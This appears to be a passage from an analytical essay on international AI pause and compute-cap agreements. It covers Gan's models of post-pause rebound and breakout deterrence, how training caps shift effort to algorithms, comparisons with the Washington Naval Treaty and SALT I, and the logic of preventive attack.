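The boost from AI depends on how capable the AI is and not on the date. A laboratory therefore needs the same total amount of research capacity to cover the stretch whenever it starts. If capacity is 1 at first and doubles every year, it adds up to about 31.7 over 18 months. After a 24-month pause, capacity starts at 4, and the laboratory accumulates the same 31.7 in 6.5 months. For a pause of d months, the time needed afterwards is

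t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ 2^(d/12))

| Length of pause (months) | Compute at restart, compared with the beginning | Months to cover the stretch | Month of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 12 | 4 times | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| 24 | 16 times | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| 36 | 64 times | 3.6 | 39.6 |
| 60 | 1,024 times | 1.0 | 61.0 |

A two-year pause thus delays the final system by 12.5 months, from month 18 to month 30.5, and makes the stretch almost three times as fast. Gan attributes three quarters of the danger in a full-speed run to the second half of the rise in capability. That half takes about three months without a pause and about six weeks after a two-year pause.

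In the model, progress returns almost fully to trend over a longer stretch. If the stretch took five years at full speed, the same two-year pause would delay its end by less than two months, because the research missed early on would be small compared with the research done later. The model leaves out losses of staff, experience and investment that Stein-Perlman and AI Impacts describe, so it probably overstates the rebound from any given amount of compute.

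Davidson expects a stronger rebound than Gan does. He uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, while Gan's assumption about diminishing returns makes it only about three times as fast. Davidson calculates that if a pause broke down in 2033, the explosion would take a couple of weeks. On Gan's assumption, it would take more than a month. Both the fivefold and threefold figures are judgements, and no one has yet observed such an explosion.

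### How a lead turns into time to respond

Growing compute also helps a state that breaks the agreement during the pause. In Gan's model, a follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already achieved. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month and at first accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress.

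If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. In a simplified version with constant research speeds, the follower starts 100 points behind and initially gains 13.3 points a month through diffusion and 3.3 through its own research. At that combined speed it would catch up in six months, but diffusion adds only 6.7 points a month when 50 points remain. The follower is therefore still 31 points behind after six months and needs 12 months to catch up.

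The general formula for this simplified case is

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. In the example, δ is 0.133 and u is 4.

A follower might instead obey a joint pause for two years and then secretly resume development. The gap and what the follower can learn from the leader are the same as before. But the follower has 16 times as much compute, so its own research is four times as fast at the same level of capability. This helps most near the end, when diffusion has faded. The follower catches up in 5.7 months instead of 12.

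The leader's response window is the time its rival would need to catch up minus the time the leader would need to restart its own programme. If the leader could restart at once, an inspection system that takes ten months to discover a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when the rival would need only 8.6 months to catch up. A treaty body that compared only the two sides' best models would not detect that the window had shrunk.

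### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. He gives each country 1 point for surviving and 4 more for full control of the technology. If both advance or both pause, each can expect half of that control. Development subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do.

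| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breach in time will restart its programme, because racing is then worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The violator's payoff then falls from 3.2 to 1.0. If p is the chance that a breach is discovered in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, and complying is worth 2.5. A country therefore complies if p is at least 32 percent.

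That standard is easy to meet, but it only leaves cheaters worse off on average. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Governments that see a rival's successful breakout as a mortal danger would want that chance to be much lower, which would require more monitoring than Gan's minimum.

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a continuing breach. The chance that they find it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a 32 percent chance requires m to be at least 0.383 ÷ w. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

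Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 points times the number of findings a month. Each country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.0556, findings a month. That amount of monitoring is enough only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
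|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries prefer it to paying for the monitoring. The window passes its critical length at month 18.9, after which inspectors could still deter cheating, but the countries would no longer agree to pay for the monitoring.

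### How the date moves

The date is sensitive to several of Gan's choices. Each row below changes one feature of the main example, in which the two countries plan a 36-month pause and can restart immediately.

| Change | Last month in which both countries will cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
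| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research while they comply | 25.5 |

Cheaper monitoring has the largest benefit. At half the cost, cooperation lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the pause remains for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. The game does not cover a violator that carries a head start past the end of the pause, which could be the main temptation in the final months.

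Near-equal rivals have less time because the follower relies on its own research instead of diffusion, and that research does not slow down as the gap closes and grows with compute. At the start of the pause, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, they could at least begin to cooperate.

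If the countries are equally capable, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. The other side's time to respond then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Gan's equation for this case also gives the rebound calculated above, because the response time and the rebound both depend on how quickly growing compute covers a fixed distance.

Matched safety research lengthens cooperation without slowing the follower's catch-up. Gan estimates that the research would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month joint pause by about a third. If the 10 percent risk in the payoff table falls by the same proportion, to 6.8 percent, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to about 2.6. Both countries then have less to gain from cheating and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is long enough. The benefit would be smaller if inspectors found it expensive to check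 that the research was real.

### What the numbers can and cannot support

Gan does not claim to have estimated how long a treaty would last. He found no evidence to guide his values for survival and control, and he chose the cost of monitoring himself. The 18-month stretch, the follower's lag and its 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The perceived danger affects the date much more than the length of the stretch does. Doubling the stretch to 36 months moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1.

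In Gan's own simulation, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. When he replaces the mild risks in the payoff table with those from the simulation, the leader would at first rather wait than restart after a breach. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous. Cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4, and it would end almost immediately if racing at full speed carried a 25 percent risk for a single developer.

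The follower in the main example may also be too weak to represent China. Its own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. Davidson reports that before the agreement in Plan A, the United States has 80 percent of the world's compute and China 8 percent. With a tenth of America's compute, used equally well, China's own research would run at about 32 percent of the American speed. In Gan's calculations for stronger followers, cooperation at that speed would end between month 2.5 and month 8.

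Slower growth in compute would push the date back. Gan takes his doubling time from the compute used in training runs, which can grow faster than a laboratory's stock of compute if the laboratory devotes a larger share of it to training. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's model. At the lower rate, the 18-month stretch would take about 10.5 months after a two-year pause, instead of 6.5. However, Epoch AI measured the stock in dollars, and a dollar buys more computing each year, so the real difference is smaller.

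Even a successful breakout might not decide the contest. Gan assumes that losing the lead during the pause is itself a strategic loss, for example because the follower can use its advantage at once. In one of his simulations, the follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, which waits the full 36 months. The leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6, because it has far more compute. If only the final stage matters, cheating gives this follower no decisive advantage.

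The benefit of a pause also depends on whether the first country to reach the final stage can stop the other from causing a catastrophe. If it can, a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk from 80 percent in a race to 7 percent. If it cannot, and the other country continues developing until it also reaches the final stage, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 percent to 79 percent. Both calculations assume that the countries comply throughout.

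Gan's result therefore does not show that a pause which breaks down is worse than no pause. If cooperation ended at month 18.9 and both countries then raced, the leader would cover the 18-month stretch in about 8.3 months, finishing in month 27 instead of month 18. In Gan's calibration, the nine extra months of safety research, at the ordinary rate, would cut the danger of a given system to about 45 percent of what it would have been.

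A failed pause could still do harm if it ended in a secret breakout or if danger rose steeply with the speed of development. It would also bring less benefit if early safety research did not apply to later systems. Whether the attempt was worthwhile depends on these conditions, not on when cooperation ends.

### Limits on the stock of chips

Governments could control how quickly laboratories use the accumulated compute after a pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also by Gan, shows that a laboratory starting a year late could follow the original 18-month course with an eighth of its compute instead of half. After a two-year pause, it would need only 1/32. The rest could serve customers or support safety research. A rule that held laboratories to the original pace would remove the rebound, but both governments would have to keep obeying it after the pause, so it would offer no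 protection if the agreement collapsed.

Limiting the number of chips would still help if the pause collapsed, because there would be fewer chips to use. The next table applies Gan's rebound calculation to a 24-month pause with slower growth in compute. It assumes that compute returns to doubling every six months when the pause ends.

| Growth in compute during the pause | Months to cover the stretch afterwards | Month of arrival |
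|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 11.2 | 35.2 |
| Doubles every 24 months | 14.4 | 38.4 |
| None | 18.0 | 42.0 |

Slower growth in compute delays the final system, leaves more time for the dangerous stretch, and improves the response window. With no growth, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months. If compute doubled yearly during a long enough pause, cooperation could last until about month 38 instead of month 18.9, with Gan's other assumptions unchanged.

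The limit would last longest if it applied to chip factories. Data centres can be built in about four months, so a ban on building them would cause little delay if companies had stockpiled the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a state would need four to five years to build a new chip factory. Upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, so a treaty would have to restrict upgrades too.

Fewer chips could also slow the discovery of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which researchers need compute for experiments, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. However, the model excludes an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If AI could improve itself quickly on existing chips, limiting new ones would not prevent such an explosion.

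This is one reason the choice between limiting chips and limiting software is difficult. Davidson accepts that large models with readable reasoning are probably safer than smaller, more efficient ones, and adds that new methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do. He would still limit chips first, because governments that change their minds can add chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones.

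Washington and Beijing would also disagree about the level of the limit. A freeze would preserve the roughly ten-to-one American advantage in compute that Davidson describes. Plan A would instead give the United States 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent by 2040. In Gan's model, Plan A's division would shorten the response window because both countries would have more compute and because the follower would be closer to the leader.

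A strict limit might eventually have to cover consumer devices too. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if rapid economic growth greatly increased consumer hardware production, someone might quietly acquire enough for a dangerous project. If production seemed likely to roughly double from its current level, Plan A suggests that governments might cap the total and let companies trade permits within it, or require consumer chips that cannot train AI, which manufacturers could make in unlimited numbers.

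## Where effort goes when training compute is capped

When a treaty caps training runs, laboratories still have the money, engineers and chips they would have used for larger runs. They will move these resources to whatever the treaty still allows. Economists call this substitution, and it happens because a limit on one input raises the return on others that can do the same job.

How much a cap on training compute slows progress depends on how much more it costs to improve capability by other means. Suppose a laboratory has $300 million a year, and a point of capability costs $10 million through larger training runs or $15 million through better methods. Without a cap, the laboratory spends its budget on larger runs and gains 30 points a year. If a treaty forbids larger runs, it switches to better methods and gains 20, a third less. If better methods cost $60 million a point, it would gain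 only 5.

When two inputs work together, a limit on one lowers the return on the other. If researchers can test a new method only in a very large training run, a cap on large runs makes their research less productive. Much of the disagreement about training caps is over whether better algorithms can replace compute or depend on it.

### Efficiency gains under a fixed cap

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The table shows how effective compute grows under a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP if efficiency rises threefold or sixfold a year.

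| Years after the cap begins | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

After three years under the cap, effective compute is 27 times its starting level in the slower case and 216 times in the faster one. If training compute had also quadrupled every year, as Gan assumes for AI without a limit, both figures would be 64 times as high. On a logarithmic scale, the cap removes 56 percent of the growth in the slower case and 44 percent in the faster one.

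Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability constant. After three years, the cap would be 3.7 × 10²² FLOP in the slower case and 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in the faster one. The second figure is below 10²² FLOP, the level at which inspectors begin to supervise training in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The true rate of gain in algorithmic efficiency is not well known. The draft uses a threefold annual gain, from a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues for language models trained between 2012 and 2023. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, or roughly 6-fold to 150-fold over three years. The case that assumes a sixfold annual gain lies just above that interval. The estimate also leaves out most of what laboratories have since gained by training models to reason.

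The term "algorithmic progress" is questionable because it covers improvements in data as well as algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as a fall, from either source, in the training compute needed for a given capability. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that data accounts for a large part of it. If so, a ban on new model designs would still let companies improve their models by buying, writing and filtering training data.

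More importantly, algorithmic efficiency may not keep improving at its historical rate under a cap. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most efficiency gains in initial training over the past decade came from methods that help more as training runs grow. For example, a new method might need half the compute of an old one in a small run, a tenth in a medium run and a fiftieth in a large run. As laboratories scaled up, they would measure a steady improvement in efficiency without inventing anything further. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that analysts may have mistaken this effect for continual new discoveries. A cap that stops runs from growing would also stop this part of the improvement.

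According to MIT FutureTech, the methods that helped equally at every size gave a total gain of less than tenfold. Over ten years, that is less than 1.26-fold a year, or less than a doubling in three years instead of a 27-fold rise. Even a doubling is probably too low a forecast, because researchers under a cap could still invent methods that work well at the size the cap allows.

### How much compute past discoveries needed

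*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in initial training that were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI draft, added up the compute used in each innovation's experiments and noted how powerful the hardware was.

Many of the discoveries took little compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 discoveries took almost none, mostly because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which divides the memory a training run needs among many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 Nvidia H100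 chips.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could have made under a compute limit. Capping total compute at the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

None of the 36 innovations in Barnett's data took as much compute as the MIRI draft's upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and 24 took less than its lower threshold of 10²², below which anyone may train without approval. The thresholds would have been even looser in practice, because they apply to single runs and Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper.

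Newer innovations have needed more compute. Seven of the eight from 2024 took over 10²² FLOP. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, Barnett finds that the FLOP required grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware required about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued, the median innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s, and a cap at that level might slow research noticeably.

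The study is biased in both directions. It leaves out failed experiments, follow-up tests at larger scale and unpublished work at closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so real research probably used much more compute than the papers report. But the researchers in the sample had little reason to save compute. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small models.

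Later work is more favourable to caps, though less direct. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) base their link between compute and progress partly on the steady growth of both compute and the length of tasks AI can complete from 2019 to 2025. Two steady trends cannot show that one drives the other, and they call their additional experimental evidence limited. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* also treats algorithms and data as important mainly because they let compute grow.

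There are clear exceptions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalization, a technique that keeps the numbers inside a model within a stable range. A cap would not have stopped anyone from finding it, because it sped up training in the much smaller networks of 2016, and many current models still use it.

Discoveries made with little compute also matter after a cap ends. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) examines whether methods developed this way still work with a lot of compute. If they do, research during a pause adds to the compute overhang. A laboratory with 100 times the permitted compute and methods 27 times as efficient could increase its effective compute 2,700-fold in its first unrestricted run.

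### Longer reasoning, smaller runs and military uses

A company that cannot train a larger model can spend more compute on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many attempts and keeping the best. If an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, a million answers take 10²¹. Using 100 times as much compute on every answer would raise the total to 10²³, but using that much on only 10,000 answers would take 10²¹, the same as a million ordinary answers. Companies pay for training once but for extra compute on every answer, so they would use the extra compute mainly where a good answer is worth a great deal, such as in finding flaws in an adversary's software or in scientific research, including AI research.

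The MIRI draft only partly addresses inference. Its article on research names better training methods, while the commentary says a ban would need to cover inference methods too. The draft does not limit ordinary inference. Scher and colleagues consider that acceptable because it was not obvious to them that the models of August 2025 could do much towards building superintelligence. That judgement would need to be rechecked for the models that exist when a treaty starts.

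A cap on each run also encourages laboratories to do more runs. The compute for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP is enough for a hundred runs of 10²⁴, each producing a model for a different purpose. A laboratory could also keep training a model it finished before the treaty. The draft restricts this by limiting additional training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. Any run above 10²² FLOP also needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check that it uses only techniques on an approved list.

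Small experiments remain unrestricted because the draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, operate outside its monitored facilities. Such a cluster needs about a week for a run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. It is therefore too slow to be much use for training a forbidden model, but it could complete 50 research runs a year just below the level that requires approval. Of the 23 innovations for which Barnett gives a hardware figure, 15 needed no more hardware than this.

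Companies could also keep buying chips to use after the limit ends. Under the draft, chip production can continue, but the council of governments that runs the agreement can cap annual output if stockpiles grow too large.

Some of the remaining effort could go into military competition. A government that cannot have a better general model than its rival can still connect its existing models to more drones, sensors and cyber units. The MIRI draft permits research on specific applications as long as it does not advance general abilities. These military uses probably bring superintelligence no closer, but they give each side more reason to fear the other. The draft also allows less intrusive inspection of sensitive sites, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may refuse anything stricter. A lightly inspected military data centre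 would be an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

### Work outside the agreement

Companies and researchers might also move to a country that has not signed. How much this matters depends on how far behind that country is and on whether new methods reach it. If its largest possible training run has a fiftieth of the compute behind today's best models, and efficiency rises threefold a year, it can match those models in about 3.6 years without more chips. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it needs about 2.2 years.

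Without new methods, the country would need chips. Under the MIRI draft, members would refuse nearly all sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside the agreement but could trade chips with each other under supervision. This would give countries that want an AI industry a reason to join. States outside could still rent computing power inside member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, though the draft suggests that members could end this too. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a special difficulty because its status is contested. It is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement, and Scher and colleagues propose something similar for AI.

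An agreement can restrict chips more easily than people. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. It forbids members to fund, teach, host or help banned research anywhere, so that a company cannot avoid the limits by employing someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. But it would not cover a researcher who emigrated to a country outside the agreement. Even with few chips there, the researcher could work on efficient methods, which would help that country most.

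Export limits could therefore slow a small outside project, but they could not hold it back indefinitely if the signatories kept publishing better methods. Finke's withdrawal clause addresses this same danger.

### Banning research or steering it

The MIRI draft and Plan A both accept that a training cap is not enough, but they respond in nearly opposite ways. The MIRI draft would restrict algorithmic progress as well as compute. An international office would classify restricted research as either banned, which members would have to stop, or controlled, which they would have to monitor. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training, training spread across distant sites, and better AI chips.

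Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see three dangers in leaving it unrestricted. First, ordinary progress would make smaller and smaller clusters dangerous, until inspectors had to worry about home computers. Second, a sudden advance could do the same with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, someone might find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than present methods.

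Plan A allows capability to rise but favours growth through compute over better algorithms, because algorithms leak. A researcher can memorise a new method and take it elsewhere, and nobody can undo the leak. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would reach secret projects under three arrangements. The guesses are 67 percent if companies published nearly all their research, 47 percent if they worked behind a security boundary and released edited reports, and 14 percent if researchers could not leave or communicate with the outside.

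The table shows what those guesses imply if official projects increase their effective compute 100-fold and each percentage is a share of that increase, measured in powers of ten.

| Arrangement | Gain to a secret project if all growth comes from algorithms | Gain if half the growth comes from chips |
|---|---|---|
| Open research | 22-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Edited reports | 8.7-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Researchers kept on site | 1.9-fold | 1.4-fold |

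Leaks can help a secret project because not all the growth comes from chips. The plan nevertheless recommends open research, which leaks the most. The two governments would limit how quickly companies improved their algorithms, and companies would publish their findings but keep model weights secure. The authors think bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects, and they want outside experts to be able to check whether a new system is safe. Publication also weakens the motive to race, as it does in Gan's model.

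Leaving research legal is an advantage over the MIRI draft, which bans it. A ban makes discoveries rarer because most people stop doing the research, but it also makes each discovery more valuable to anyone who continues in secret, because no one else has it.

One critic commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open research will probably produce a method efficient enough for superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that no rule about data centres could contain it. They wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to stricter rules given political support and a way to reduce the harm.

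If most efficiency gains appear only in large runs, a published method would be of little use to a secret project with few chips, and Plan A's openness would do less harm than its own leak figures suggest. In that case, a plain cap on compute would also slow algorithmic progress fairly well. One participant in the same discussion prefers that approach, letting algorithms advance while heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thinks it could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years. The follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* describes such a version as easier to enforce. But if discoveries that need little compute, like those in Barnett's list, can still add up to a threefold gain each year, the case for restricting research becomes much stronger.

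### The Washington Naval Treaty and the cruisers

Navies faced the same substitution problem a century ago. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also stopped most construction of new capital ships for ten years and, as Scher and colleagues note, required the navies to scrap dozens of existing ones.

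The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a country could have. Navies soon treated the maximum as the standard. Over the life of the treaty, the United States ordered 18 cruisers with guns of about that size, Britain and Australia 15, Japan 12, and France and Italy 7 each, for a total of 59. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cruiser limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set one for the three largest navies and extended the pause in battleship construction to the end of 1936.

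Japan responded to the new limit with another substitution. It had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it built four large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each and designed them to take heavier guns later. After the treaties lapsed, it replaced the 6-inch guns with ten 8-inch guns per ship.

Still, total naval building was probably smaller than it would have been without the treaty. The 59 cruisers, at 10,000 tons each, came to at most 590,000 tons on paper, spread over more than a decade. The United States alone gave up twelve unfinished battleships and battlecruisers of about 43,000 tons each, or some 520,000 tons, although it turned two of the hulls into aircraft carriers. Britain and Japan also cancelled large ships. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for the whole American programme. But the navies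 would have built some of the cruisers anyway, and Japan's naval spending, which took nearly a third of the national budget in 1921, fell by roughly half within a few years.

The treaty also changed what the navies competed to build. It allowed aircraft carriers, and Japan and the United States each converted two unfinished capital ships into carriers. By 1942 carriers mattered more than the battleships the treaty had limited.

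Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and the limits lapsed on December 31, 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was far over the treaty's limit of 35,000. By then Japan had seized Manchuria and Germany was rearming, so the treaty's end was at most one of several causes of the new race. The treaty had held back battleship building for fourteen years, but it hadn't removed the reasons countries wanted to build them.

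### SALT I and the warheads

SALT I limited a weapon for which both sides had, or would soon have, a better substitute. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could add submarine launchers only up to a ceiling, mostly by replacing older launchers. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile.

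By then, engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The American Minuteman III carried three, and the submarine-launched Poseidon about ten. By replacing 550 single-warhead missiles with Minuteman IIIs, the United States added 1,100 warheads without building any new launchers. The table gives approximate totals, including bombs carried by aircraft.

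| | 1972 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| American land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| American strategic warheads and bombs | 5,700 | 8,500 |
| Soviet strategic warheads and bombs | 2,500 | 4,000 |

American warheads rose by about half during the freeze and Soviet ones by 60 percent. The agreement did not start this buildup, since the United States had deployed its first multiple-warhead missiles in 1970, two years before signing, and the Soviet Union was bound to follow. Both would probably have added these warheads without the freeze, and the Soviet Union might have added launchers too. It had built more than 200 land-based launchers a year in the late 1960s, though the pace was already falling by 1972. A separate treaty signed the same day removed one reason to add warheads by limiting the missile defences they would have to overwhelm.

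The rivalry was perhaps slightly smaller overall than it would have been without the agreement, and it certainly took a different form. That form was worse in one respect, because a single missile could now threaten several of the other side's silos. When the freeze expired in October 1977, both governments said they would keep observing it while they negotiated a successor, and neither rushed to build launchers, which had become less important to both sides than the warheads they carried.

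Algorithmic efficiency is closer to the warheads than to the cruisers, because it was improving quickly before anyone proposed a cap on training compute and laboratories would pursue it with or without one. The Washington treaty prevented a great deal of shipbuilding because cruisers were a poor replacement for battleships. How much AI development a training cap would prevent depends on whether algorithms can keep improving once training runs stop growing.

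## How a limit changes the case for preventive attack

A state that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI might use force to stop it. The attack would be preventive if the state thought acting now was better than facing a stronger rival later, and pre-emptive if it believed the rival was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive. Its strike on Egypt's airfields in 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed near the border, is the usual example of pre-emption. Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would be preventive even if the run had only a day left, because a training run is not an attack.

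Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, counts cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination as forms of preventive attack. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, AI models or the people who build them.

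### Why a declining state might attack

War is costly, so two states can usually find a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is strong enough to do so. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different explanations of war.

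Suppose two countries, one of them declining, share benefits worth 5 points a year for twenty years, or 100 points in all. If the declining country attacks today, it has a 60 percent chance of winning all the benefits, but it would lose 10 points from the fighting, so attacking is worth 50 points. In peacetime, each country's yearly share matches its chance of winning a war, though either can concede more to the other.

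In a year, the rising country will finish an AI system that cuts the declining country's chance of winning to 30 percent. If the declining country waits, it can get at most all 5 points in the first year and 30 percent of the remaining 95, a total of 33.5, so it does better to attack.

Both countries would be better off if the rising one went on giving its rival 60 percent. But once it has the system, it has no reason to do so. It also cannot pay enough in advance, because the declining country already gets 3 of the first year's 5 points. In this example, the declining country attacks if

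(p − q) × F > c + k

where p and q are its chances of winning before and after the shift, F is the value of the benefits that come after the shift, c is what war would cost it, and k is the most its rival can concede beforehand. Here the left side is 28.5 and the right side is 12. Powell's own condition is more general, but it also compares the shift in power with what peace saves.

### How a limit moves the danger

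A limit acts mainly on the left side of that condition. The table assumes that power stays where it is while the limit lasts.

| Case | Loss from the shift | Cost of war plus possible concessions | Does the declining country attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 28.5 | 12 | Yes, in year 1 |
| Limit lasts all twenty years | 0 | 12 | No |
| Five-year limit, then a fall to 30 percent | 22.5 | 12 | Yes, in year 5 |
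| Five-year limit, then a fall to 45 percent | 11.25 | 12 | No |

In the third case, the declining country has no reason to attack in the first four years, because it will be just as strong a year later. In year 5 it has its last chance to fight on good terms. The limit has delayed the danger of war by four years, to the end date. The danger passes if the two countries used those years to make the coming shift smaller, as in the fourth case.

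The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose that after five years the ceiling on AI rises slowly, so that the declining country's chance of winning falls by 2 percentage points a year and reaches 30 percent only in year 20. The rising country can keep the peace by conceding all the benefits in years 5 and 6. The total decline is the same as in the third case, but the declining country never loses more by waiting a year than its rival can make up. This favours limits that loosen in steps over limits that expire all at once, especially if unused compute has piled up.

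The danger of a preventive attack can also arise before the limit expires. If compute keeps growing, a state has less time to respond to a breakout, as in Gan's model, and it may eventually doubt that it can respond in time. Attacking the rival's data centres while both sides are still complying could then look safer than waiting and risking a surprise breakout.

The terms of the limit determine which country is declining relative to its rival. A shared cap gives the leader the stronger motive to attack, while a freeze at present levels gives the follower more reason to fear the end of the freeze.

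### Shifts that are hard to see

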